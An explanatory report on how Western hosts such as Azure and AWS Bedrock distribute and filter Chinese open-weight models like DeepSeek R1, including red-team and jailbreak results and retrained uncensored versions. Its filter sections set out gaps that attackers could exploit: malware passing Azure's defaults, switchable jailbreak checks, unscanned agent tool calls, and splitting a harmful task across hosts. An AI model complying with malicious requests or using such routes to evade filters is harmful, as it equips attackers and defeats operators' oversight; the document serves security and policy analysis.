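# Pressure on Western hosts and deployers of Chinese open-weight AI models

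## How a Chinese open-weight model reaches a Western user

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model because its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, are public. Since January 2025, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have released many of the strongest open-weight models, and Western firms have adopted them. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell access to them from their own data centres. The search company Perplexity has retrained one. Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have built them into their products or operations.

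Western regulators, legislators and security researchers object to some of what these models do and to how their developers handle data. The developers, the companies that trained and released the models, are hard to reach from Europe or the United States. The distributors, meaning all the firms between a developer and the end user, are much easier to reach, and some of the pressure has moved to them. DeepSeek's R1 has passed through every stage of this distribution chain, and a distributor's options for dealing with a complaint depend on its place in the chain.

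### From DeepSeek to a Western product

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. That day, DeepSeek (2025) made R1 available to anyone on its website and through its application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other companies' software send prompts to the model for a fee. It also released the weights, so anyone could download them and run the model without DeepSeek.

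R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). It is too large for an ordinary computer, which is one reason customers rent it from a cloud company. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1, and some of these fit on a personal computer.

A model's licence sets what a downloader may do with it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model free of charge, as long as the copyright notice stays with the copies. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the terms of other Chinese releases. Alibaba's Qwen3 carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which is similarly permissive and adds a grant of patent rights. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a modified MIT licence that also requires any product with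 more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. The licence for DeepSeek's V3, released a month before R1, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use.

Licence terms may tighten again. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party noted in a joint report (2026) that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. According to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Washington was preparing sanctions on some Chinese AI companies, and Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions that would cover open weights. A stricter licence on the next model would not change the terms for R1, because the MIT licence has no clause for recalling copies.

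DeepSeek placed the weights on Hugging Face, the best-known public repository for AI models, and added the licence file there on the day of release. A host can download a copy, load it onto its own machines and sell access. Running a trained model is called inference. The computer breaks the prompt into tokens, uses the weights to calculate a likely next token, adds that token to the text and repeats. The weights do not change during inference, and the calculation needs no connection to the developer, so a copy of R1 in Virginia can run without any link to DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

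From 30 January 2025, AWS customers could deploy R1 through the marketplace of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, or import their own copy of the weights. By March, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon managed the whole deployment and customers only had to send requests. Microsoft put R1 on GitHub and in the catalogue of Azure AI Foundry, its equivalent of Bedrock. In *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog*, Microsoft describes safety testing before the listing and a content filter that is on by default, and promises smaller versions for Windows PCs.

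Someone may retrain a model before it goes into a product, which changes its weights. Perplexity retrained R1 to remove political censorship and released the result as R1 1776. Retraining is common. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025, 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were derived from Chinese originals.

The last firm in the chain is the deployer, which builds the model into a product under its own name. Perplexity offered R1 in its search product, and its chief executive said the model ran in American and European data centres, according to Digiday's *A deep(er) dive into DeepSeek’s privacy policies*. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and one of them powers an assistant for guests and hosts. A guest who asks that assistant about a refund has no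 particular reason to think that Alibaba made the underlying model. The House Homeland Security Committee stressed that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

### The DeepSeek app and the same weights elsewhere

Much of the early alarm about "DeepSeek" concerned its app and website, which run on computers the company operates. People often extended that alarm to the model, which others can download and run on their own computers.

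A person who types into DeepSeek's app sends the text to DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2026) tells users in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores their personal data in China. Under the terms of use that DeepSeek (2026) updated in March, Chinese law governs any dispute, and either side may sue in the courts in Hangzhou, where the company has its registered office. DeepSeek limits its total liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. It also reserves the right to filter what users do and to close their accounts.

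DeepSeek's own service has had failings that do not concern the model weights. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with over a million lines of chat histories and access keys. Early in February Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had found code in the website's login page with links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company barred from operating in the United States.

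When Amazon or Microsoft hosts DeepSeek's weights, the customer's contract is with the host. DeepSeek receives no prompts, has no customer account to suspend and cannot apply its filters. AWS states that it does not share inputs or outputs with any model provider.

A Western app can also call DeepSeek's own API, which sends its users' prompts to DeepSeek even though those users never see DeepSeek's name. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover them and leaves the app's developer responsible for informing them. If a product page says "Uses DeepSeek", readers therefore cannot tell whether their prompts reach DeepSeek unless the firm also says whose servers it uses.

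### What each distributor controls

The powers listed in the table below depend mostly on who holds the model files and who runs the computers. One company can appear in several rows. Airbnb, for instance, customises the models it deploys.

| Distributor | Can see | Can change | Can refuse | Can withdraw | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository (Hugging Face) | Downloads and published derivatives | The model's page, warnings and conditions of access | Uploads, and accounts that break its rules | The files on its own site | See how people use a downloaded copy, or recall it |
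| Managed host (Azure, AWS Bedrock) | Accounts and volume of use; prompts and answers cross its machines, and its contract limits what it may read or keep | Default filters, price, data-centre region | Customers, and single prompts or answers | Its own service, for all customers at once | Stop a customer from taking the same weights elsewhere |
| Reseller on another firm's marketplace (Fireworks on Azure) | Its own sales, and traffic if it runs the servers | Its own version and settings | Its own customers | Its own listing | Keep the listing if the marketplace owner removes it, or affect other sellers' copies |
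| Retrainer (Perplexity with R1 1776) | Its training data and its tests of the model | The weights, and so the behaviour | To publish the new version | Its own version, from places it controls | Alter the original, or fix copies that others have downloaded |
| Deployer (Airbnb, Cursor) | What its users type and what they do next | Instructions to the model, filters, choice of model | Users, topics and tasks | The model from its product | Change the weights, if it only rents access |
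| Firm running its own copy | Everything that passes through its system | Everything, including the weights | Any use by its own staff or systems | Its own copy | Count on an outside check, unless it buys one |

Hosts routinely withdraw models. R1 has been a "Legacy" model on AWS since 30 September 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. New customers cannot start using it, existing ones may lose access after 15 days of inactivity, and requests to it will fail after 30 March 2027. AWS gave the same dates to models from Meta, Google and Mistral, so this looks routine rather than a response to critics. Azure's date for R1 was 13 August 2026.

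Newer Chinese models have taken R1's place. AWS announced models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai on a single day in 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*). Microsoft sells and manages a summer 2026 DeepSeek model directly on Azure (*DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*).

A model can have two sellers even within one catalogue. In its mid-2026 retirement schedule, Microsoft listed DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 among the models that Azure sells itself, and again under Fireworks, an American company that sells through Azure's marketplace. To take V3.2 off Azure, Microsoft would have had to remove both entries, and doing so would not have removed the files from Hugging Face.

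### Three complaints

Critics tend to raise three objections to Chinese models together: user data reaches China, the models censor political answers, and they help with dangerous tasks. A host can do much more about some of these than others.

Hosting a Chinese open-weight model in the United States or Europe largely resolves the concern that users' data will reach China. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble who studied a year of regulatory action against DeepSeek, concludes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that an organisation running the model itself sends nothing to DeepSeek and so avoids Chinese laws that could compel disclosure. Meinhardt and colleagues extend the point to trusted cloud hosts. The two House committees, which had reason to stress the danger, also accepted, according to IANS, that a firm is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China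 if it keeps the models on American servers.

Some ordinary software risks remain. The security company Protect AI found the official R1 files clean, but it also found altered versions on Hugging Face that could run hostile code when loaded. The official configuration also requires the user to permit code from the repository to run, which calls for care. Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of a hidden backdoor in the weights of an advanced AI system. Data that stays out of China can still cross a border. The fully managed R1 launched in three American regions, so a European customer's prompts left Europe.

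Much of the political censorship in Chinese models comes from training, so it remains when a Western company hosts them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 and ran them from downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's own service filters did not affect the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models in the comparison.

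How much of this a Western user sees depends on the language and the subject. In a later test by NIST, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A customer-service assistant that answers in English about cancelled bookings will seldom have this problem, but a search engine or a history tutor might have it every day.

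The evidence that these models help with dangerous requests is stronger. CAISI tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Under one common technique, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, R1-0528 (an update of R1), complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Some suspicion is fair, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which released these results with a boast about American dominance, but private testers found much the same weakness. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 broke R1 with three separate techniques. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100% of attempts in every area they tried.

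Part of this third problem applies to open-weight models from any country. Anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals, and the House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for a recent model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). A host cannot stop someone from doing this on machines rented elsewhere.

A host can add a guardrail for its own customers, which is a filter outside the model that checks prompts and answers. A good guardrail may stop many dangerous requests, such as those for instructions for an attack, provided that the customer leaves it on. But it cannot supply information that the model censors, such as a paragraph on Tiananmen Square. Fixing that requires retraining the model or using a different one.

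### Why critics turn to distributors

European regulators acted against the developer first. Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek's service within 72 hours, and investigations followed in 13 European jurisdictions. DeepSeek replied at first that European law did not apply to it. It appointed an EU representative only in late May 2025, after the Greek authority took action, and it still stores European users' data in China. According to Christakis, its downloads rose 960% during the period of greatest regulatory pressure. Hostile coverage in the Western press does not appear to have hurt it much either, and it has a dominant position in China to rely on.

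South Korea's privacy regulator, which had a record of ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawful data, had more success. DeepSeek suspended its service there, gave users a way to keep their data out of training, and restored the service within ten weeks. So the developer can respond to a regulator it takes seriously. But the Korean case concerned the app, and suspending the app doesn't affect a bank or hospital that runs R1 on its own servers.

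Companies that use downloaded models have little leverage over the developers, because they do not pay them. Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them.

Distributors have offices, operating licences and shareholders in the countries where the critics live, so officials there can put pressure on them, though they may still refuse. When Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the DeepSeek app from their stores as illegal content, both companies declined. The House committees had more success with a smaller request. They asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for documents and briefings, and obtained internal evaluation records that no one in Washington could have got from companies in Hangzhou.

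## The filters and checks that cloud hosts add

A company might run its customer-service assistant on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which it rents from Microsoft through Azure. If someone asks the assistant to write a program that steals passwords, Microsoft can check the prompt before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. It can also watch the company's account for a pattern of abuse. Microsoft could also have tested the model beforehand and declined to sell it.

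Hosts differ in how much of the filtering they set up themselves. Microsoft attaches a filter by default to the models it sells. Amazon provides the components for a filter and recommends that customers build one.

### A request on Azure

Microsoft applies a guardrail named DefaultV2 by default to text models that customers rent directly from it. The guardrail uses Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's set of classifiers trained to recognise harmful text. The classifiers run alongside the DeepSeek model without changing its weights, so the same guardrail works with a model from any developer.

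The prompt goes to the classifiers first. They grade it for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, rating each as safe, low, medium or high. By default they block anything at medium or above, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* defines the grades. A medical or journalistic account of violence is safe, and offensive language or a fight in a video game is low. Depictions of someone seeking and carrying out harmful instructions are medium, and explicit instructions for severe harm are high. A separate classifier checks the prompt for jailbreaks.

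If a prompt fails the filter's check, the model never receives it. Microsoft returns an error to the customer's software describing the rule that stopped the prompt, and the assistant then has to give its user some reply. The filter sometimes blocks legitimate content, and Microsoft's troubleshooting advice for guardrails has an entry on this problem. In the older version of Microsoft's portal, customers pay for both the filter and the model even when the filter blocks a request.

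If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer, and the classifiers check it for the same four kinds of harm. By default, Microsoft also checks answers for known text, such as song lyrics, and for code that matches public repositories.

None of these checks targets malicious software. Microsoft's definition of violence includes weapons and terrorism, but a password-stealing program fits none of the four categories well, and the only default check on code looks for copying. The jailbreak classifier might catch a disguised request for such a program, but a plain one has a good chance of reaching the model, and DeepSeek's models often comply.

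Three other filters are available but off by default. One checks for indirect attacks, which are instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document or email for the model to read. Another checks for answers that the customer's source material does not support, and the third checks for personal information. A company whose assistant reads incoming email clearly needs protection against indirect attacks, but it has to know that the filter exists and switch it on.

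### What an Azure customer may change

Any customer can change the severity threshold so that the filter also blocks low-severity content or blocks only the most severe content. Customers need approval to turn a harm filter off, and Microsoft considers applications only from those that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme.

The jailbreak check is easier to remove. Microsoft lets any customer switch it off, at least in the older version of its portal. This leniency is odd for DeepSeek's models, since one of the main complaints about them is that they are easy to jailbreak.

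Microsoft seems to have tightened its rules for turning off the harm filters on DeepSeek's models. When R1 arrived in January 2025, Microsoft advertised "opt-out options for flexibility". Documentation for the older portal still describes a toggle that disables filtering on a single deployment, and warns that requests sent through some APIs go unfiltered unless the customer adds a filter separately. Older documentation applies the approval rule to OpenAI's models, while newer documentation applies it to everything Microsoft sells directly. A company that set up R1 early may therefore have run it unfiltered without asking for approval.

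A customer's programmers can also attach a different filter configuration to a single request, which overrides the deployment's configuration. An auditor who checks only the deployment's settings cannot be sure that they applied to every request.

An agent is a model that can call other software, known as tools, to do things such as search a database or send an email. Azure can scan what the agent sends to a tool and what comes back, although this feature is still in preview. A guardrail that a customer assigns to an agent completely replaces the model's guardrail. If the customer assigns none, the agent inherits the model's. In an example from Microsoft, the agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's question and the final answer but not in tool calls, so everything that passes between the model and its tools goes unscanned.

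### The same request on AWS

On Bedrock, no content filter would check the request for a password stealer unless the customer had set one up through Bedrock Guardrails. A customer creates a guardrail in the Bedrock console, adds filters for harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words or sensitive information, and writes the message users see when something is blocked. Guardrails also includes checks meant to reduce invented answers. In its walkthrough for R1, AWS used the word "politics" as its example of something to block, although the model was already notorious for avoiding political questions.

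From the start, AWS has urged customers to use Guardrails with DeepSeek's models. It "highly" recommended Guardrails in *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) and "strongly" recommended them in its launch blog. Its product page for DeepSeek's models in general, *DeepSeek in Amazon Bedrock*, still only recommends Guardrails.

There is a reasonable case for letting customers choose their own filters, since a police force that analyses threats needs different ones from a publisher of children's books. A company that designs its own filter can also block malware as a topic, which Azure's default does not do. But a small firm with no security staff will probably keep the default, which is a moderately good filter on Azure and no filter on Bedrock.

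### Logging and abuse detection

Filters check one request at a time, while abuse detection covers an account's activity over days or weeks. For the models it sells directly, Microsoft uses the classifiers' results to score each customer's use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. If the score suggests abuse, an automated system, often another language model, reviews a sample of the flagged prompts and answers. A Microsoft employee may read them if the automated review's confidence is too low.

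If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

Customers who handle confidential material and do not want Microsoft staff to read it can apply for an exemption from human review and the related storage. Microsoft may still run automated checks on exempt accounts, but it accepts that detection may be less accurate.

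Amazon commits to less. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it "may use" automated detection on Bedrock. It may also ask customers about suspicious use and suspend those who do not reply. Its staff normally have no access to prompts or answers, but AWS keeps traffic for some models for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models and all traffic from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, with exceptions for some customers.

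No Chinese model is on that list. This is probably because OpenAI and Anthropic can negotiate terms for the closed models they supply to Amazon, whereas AWS can take DeepSeek's weights from a public repository without agreeing to such terms. Special leniency towards China is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI's open-weight models are exempt too. The effect is still perverse, because AWS stores traffic for abuse detection only from American models, which resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's in the US government's tests.

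Bedrock can save prompts and answers to storage in the customer's account, but this logging is off by default, and AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* notes that it misses calls made through some of Bedrock's endpoints. A company that learns from the police that its assistant helped someone write malware may have no record of the conversation unless its own software kept one. On Azure, customers can get alerts through Defender for Cloud, a Microsoft security product. When the jailbreak check blocks an attack, Microsoft can pass the suspicious prompt and the sender's IP address to the customer's security staff.

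| Stage | Azure, for models Microsoft sells directly | AWS Bedrock, for DeepSeek's models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | On, for four kinds of harm and for jailbreaks | None until the customer creates a guardrail |
| Answer filter | On, for the same four harms and for copied text and code | None until the customer creates a guardrail |
| Available but off by default | Filters for indirect attacks, unsupported answers and personal information | All of Bedrock Guardrails, and logging of prompts and answers |
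| What the customer may switch off | Harm filters with approval; the jailbreak check without approval, at least in the older portal | Any guardrail it has created |
| Abuse detection | On, with human review of some flagged material unless the customer has an exemption | AWS "may use" automated detection, and lists no stored traffic for this purpose |

### Checks before listing

When R1 joined Azure's catalogue, Microsoft said that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The announcement gave no results, such as how many attacks Microsoft had tried or how many had succeeded, and no threshold for rejecting a model. A week later, in a post about securing DeepSeek, Microsoft repeated the statement almost word for word and added that other models in the catalogue had gone through something similar.

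The closest thing to a published result is a warning in Microsoft's model card for the May 2025 update of R1, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*. Microsoft says that it and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned than other models". According to the company, R1 appears to have had less safety training, carries a higher risk of harmful output, and scores lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft advises customers to use Azure AI Content Safety and to run their own tests.

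Azure's card for DeepSeek's original R1 carries the same warning and no safety scores. Its "Safety evaluations" section has a note that the provider has not supplied the information. The card includes about 20 capability scores supplied by the developer, on tests from competition mathematics to Chinese reading comprehension. Customers can therefore use it to compare R1 with GPT-4o at mathematics, but not to find out how much more often R1 helps with dangerous requests.

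Microsoft evidently tested R1, found it weaker than its competitors, and sold it anyway with a filter and a warning. That decision is defensible, because many customers wanted R1 for low-risk tasks such as summarising documents or writing code, and anyone who wanted it for worse purposes could download the weights. But the phrase "rigorous red teaming" suggests that R1 passed a test, and nobody outside Microsoft can tell what would have counted as failing.

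Moneypenny's (2025) launch notice, *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, shows the same tension. It reported that the model had undergone Azure's safety evaluations and, in the same paragraph, that researchers had found it scored lower than other models on safety benchmarks, about level with the original R1. It also reported that deployments had grown fourfold compared with R1 in under 36 hours, so the warning does not seem to have discouraged many customers.

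Microsoft's later announcements mention safety testing less. *Introducing DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro in Microsoft Foundry* (Savage, 2026) refers to "built-in content safety and governance" but does not mention red teaming or safety evaluation. (Microsoft Foundry is the current name of Azure AI Foundry.) The post recommends V4 Pro, the model whose safeguards Struppek and colleagues almost always defeated, for high-stakes work. Microsoft probably tested V4 too, because it says it evaluates every model it sells directly, but the announcement gives customers no test results.

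Microsoft also checks its "highest-visibility models" for malware, backdoors and tampering before release, but does not promise to do so for every model in its catalogue, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. A clean scan is useful to a company worried about sabotage, but it does not show how the model will respond to a request for malware.

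### Models that Microsoft sells but does not evaluate

Microsoft evaluates only some of the models in its catalogue. It states that models from Hugging Face or Fireworks "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The same rule covers Anthropic's models. The distinction therefore depends on who sells the model, not its country of origin.

Moonshot's Kimi models have received less scrutiny from Microsoft over time. Microsoft sold Kimi K2 Thinking directly from December 2025, as Savage (2025) announced, so it was among the models that Microsoft evaluates. Its successor, Kimi K3, reached Azure in July 2026 through Fireworks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). A company that upgraded could keep the same catalogue and billing, but Microsoft had not evaluated the newer model when Fireworks supplied it.

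Microsoft applies the DefaultV2 guardrail to Fireworks models on Azure unless the customer picks another. The guardrail is part of Azure, so a customer who rents Kimi K3 from Fireworks outside Azure would not get it. Microsoft makes no promises about how the models behave, and holds customers "solely responsible" for deciding whether a model is suitable and for any safety testing.

When Microsoft and Fireworks AI both sell a model on Azure, as they have with DeepSeek-V3.2, a customer can buy the same weights from Microsoft with its evaluation or from Fireworks with Microsoft's disclaimer. Customers could easily miss the difference. Fireworks advertises itself as a "first-party provider" inside Microsoft Foundry, operating under Microsoft's terms, and tells buyers that they need not take it on as a separate vendor. This may well be accurate about contracts and billing, but a purchasing manager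 could take it to mean that Microsoft has vetted the models.

The Fireworks route is growing in importance and often carries the newest models. Microsoft promotes it as a way to try open models before they are available directly from Azure, so customers can use them before Microsoft has evaluated them for direct sale. By August 2026 the service had left preview and offered 26 open-weight models, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft Makes 26 Fireworks AI Models Available to Startups on Azure Foundry*.

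Customers are responsible for testing these models, and Microsoft supplies a tool for it. One version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sends harmful prompts to the customer's application, and another grades the answers. The tool covers the same four kinds of harm as the default filter, along with jailbreaks, hidden instructions and copied material.

The tool works best in English and has no category for malware, so a company could run every test in it on Kimi K3 and still not know whether the model would write a password stealer. Microsoft compared the automated grades with people's on 500 short English texts for each kind of harm, and found close agreement on sexual content and self-harm but less on violence and hate. Amazon also has evaluation tools that automatically score accuracy, robustness and toxicity, and the customer has to run those too.

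### How much the filters stop

PointGuard AI, a security company, tested R1 on Azure with the content filters on and off. The company ran automated attacks and counted how often the model failed, for instance by producing malicious code or complying with a jailbreak prompt.

| Test | Failures without filters | Failures with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 37.6% | 5.0% |
| Toxic answers | 14.8% | 4.0% |
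| Leaks of training data | 32.7% | 10.0% |
| Invented answers | 50.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection (text that overrides the model's instructions) | 57.1% | 40% |
| Unsafe recommendations about the software supply chain | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Malware | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Viruses | 93.3% | 93.3% |

PointGuard sells software for testing and monitoring AI systems, so it benefits when a host's own protection looks inadequate. It does not say when it ran the test, how many attempts it made or how it configured the filters. It advised keeping R1 on Azure away from sensitive data, regulated work and critical decisions, with or without filters, and recommended its own platform for managing such risks. The figures are still useful because some of them are consistent with what the filters do.

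The jailbreak success rate fell by almost seven-eighths, which is plausible for a system with a classifier that looks for jailbreaks. PointGuard concluded only that the filters block "basic" jailbreaks. The jailbreak in the US government's tests worked far more often on the updated R1 than PointGuard's did on the unfiltered model, so these results depend heavily on the attack. An attacker who can keep trying new wording would probably succeed more often than the 5% PointGuard measured.

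The malware and virus results are the worst in the table because Azure's default filters have no category for malicious code. R1 produced such code over 90% of the time whether the filters were on or off, so they would probably have made little difference for the password stealer.

The fall in invented answers from 50.4% to zero is harder to believe, because Azure's default filters do not check whether an answer is true. The filter that detects unsupported claims is off by default and needs source documents for comparison. PointGuard may have switched it on, or the filters may have blocked the test prompts for some other reason and PointGuard may have counted those blocks as successes. PointGuard did not report how many harmless requests the filters blocked, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on this kind of test.

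Failures in the supply-chain test rose by about one percentage point, and PointGuard suggested that the filters might have interfered with the model. A change that small could just as easily be chance. PointGuard's overall risk score fell from 8.4 to 8.3 out of 10, which seems a small decrease given the large drop in jailbreaks. The company does not explain how it weighted the categories.

Azure has since retired the original R1. Microsoft's documentation still lists no default filter for malicious code, so that gap may well remain.

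### What gets past a filter

Microsoft warns on both R1 cards that the model's written reasoning may contain more harmful material than the final answer. A model might work through a dangerous request in detail and then decline it, so a user who can see the reasoning may already have what they wanted. Microsoft suggests that customers consider hiding the reasoning in finished products.

Hiding the reasoning also removes a feature that customers pay for. AWS advertises DeepSeek as AI that "shows its work" and presents the visible reasoning as a reason to trust the answers, particularly in regulated industries. A bank that wants to see how the model assessed a loan has to let its staff read the reasoning, and could accept a stricter filter on it. The operator of a public chatbot has less reason to show it.

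Filters also tend to miss a harmful task when someone splits it into harmless parts. Many components of a password-stealing program have ordinary uses, so each request may look innocent and give the classifiers nothing to flag. Azure's abuse monitoring is unlikely to help much, because it relies heavily on how often the classifiers have already found something harmful. The user can also divide the requests between Azure, Bedrock and a copy of the model on a private computer, so that no host sees the whole task.

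The default filters miss political censorship because they check for content such as violence, hate and sex, not for answers that repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan. Perplexity and Microsoft tried to change what R1 says by retraining it.

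## Retrained versions of R1 from Perplexity and Microsoft

If a user asks R1 about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it is likely to answer that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". In February 2025, Perplexity released a version retrained to answer such questions, and Microsoft released another in April.

Both companies used fine-tuning, in which a developer collects prompts, prepares the answer it wants for each, and adjusts the model's weights until the model tends to answer that way. This takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, but R1 is so large that Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, considered fine-tuning it beyond academic budgets.

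The researchers gathered about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored, leaving out any that other models flagged as harmful. R1 refused outright in fewer than 3% of cases and gave a stock answer favourable to China in the rest. Either way, it skipped the written reasoning that normally comes first. Retraining R1 only to stop it from refusing would therefore leave most of the censorship in place. The researchers saw no censorship when R1 summarised or translated sensitive articles, so a company that uses it only for such work may never notice the problem.

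### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity named its retrained model R1 1776 after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how Perplexity trained it. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text on these topics in several languages and used it to pick out 40,000 prompts, discarding any that contained personal information. It prepared a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs.

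According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of retraining R1, and Perplexity did not disclose exactly where it got them. The omission is serious because those answers taught the model what to say about Taiwan and Xinjiang. Outsiders cannot tell whether historians, Perplexity's staff or another AI model wrote them.

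Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers, although Perplexity did not say how they divided the work. The original R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5%, and R1 1776 and GPT-4o none.

The company also checked that retraining had not damaged the model's other abilities. Scores on general knowledge, reading and mathematics barely changed. The largest published difference was on a competition mathematics test, where R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%.

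Perplexity also retrained a smaller model, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of R1, and measurements of how often DeepSeek's version censors its answers vary widely. The model card for Perplexity's version, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, gives a censorship rate of 80.5% for DeepSeek's model and 0.2% for Perplexity's. Naseh and colleagues ran the same DeepSeek model on their 10,000 prompts and found censorship in only 0.15% of cases. Perplexity counted evasive and "overly sanitized" answers, while the researchers counted refusals and stock answers, and the two sets of questions differed. Even so, the gap is large, and the card does not include the questions that might explain it.

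The model card for Perplexity's full *R1 1776* model reports tests of political censorship and reasoning ability, but none of how the model responds to dangerous requests. Perplexity may have run other tests privately. The training prompts were about censored topics, and nothing in Perplexity's published method would have made R1 harder to misuse.

### Microsoft's attempt to fix both problems

Microsoft retrained R1 to remove its political censorship and to make it refuse harmful requests more often. It trained the new model, MAI-DS-R1, on about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples, according to its Azure model card, *MAI-DS-R1*. The safety examples came from the public training data for Tulu 3, an open model. Some have little to do with danger and instead teach a model how to handle incomplete questions and questions about its personal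 preferences.

Microsoft ran both sets of prompts through R1 itself to produce the reasoning and answers. The card does not explain how Microsoft got uncensored answers from a censored model or how it checked them. In a later summary of the training data, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it used AI-generated material. It did not say whether the data included personal information, only that the company follows the relevant laws.

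Microsoft then compared the original R1, Perplexity's version and its own. It used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages to test for censorship, and 320 prompts from HarmBench, a public test set, to test how the models handled harmful requests. The table shows some of the results.

| Microsoft's test | Original R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored answers on blocked topics | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
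| Relevance of answers on those topics (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful answers, all requests | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful answers, misinformation | 50.0% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
| Harmful answers, chemical and biological threats | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Harmful answers, cybercrime | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

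Perplexity's model was almost as uncensored as Microsoft's but scored lower for relevance, so it seems to have given more answers that didn't quite address the question. It also scored eight points lower than the original R1 on school mathematics in Chinese, a weakness that Perplexity's own benchmarks had not revealed.

On harmful requests, R1 1776 did slightly worse than R1, the model it came from. The percentages correspond to 141 harmful answers from R1, 154 from R1 1776 and 67 from MAI-DS-R1, out of 320 each. The 13-answer difference between R1 and R1 1776 could be chance, and most of it came from requests for misinformation. A quarter of the requests involved copyright, which few people would call dangerous. Without those, the rates are about 34% for R1, 38% for R1 1776 and 19% for MAI-DS-R1, so Microsoft's model still does better than R1.

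Microsoft chose the tests and was promoting its own model over a competitor's, so it had an interest in the result. Even by its own figures, MAI-DS-R1 still gave harmful answers to more than a third of the cybercrime requests, the area in which Azure's default filters also do least. The card mentions no jailbreaks, so a determined attacker would probably get harmful answers more often.

The card scores the models' written reasoning separately from their final answers. On chemical and biological threats, half of the original R1's reasoning was harmful, compared with 36% of its answers. This supports Microsoft's advice to consider hiding the reasoning from users. In MAI-DS-R1, the harmful share of the reasoning fell to 17%, so retraining reduced harmful content that a filter on final answers would miss.

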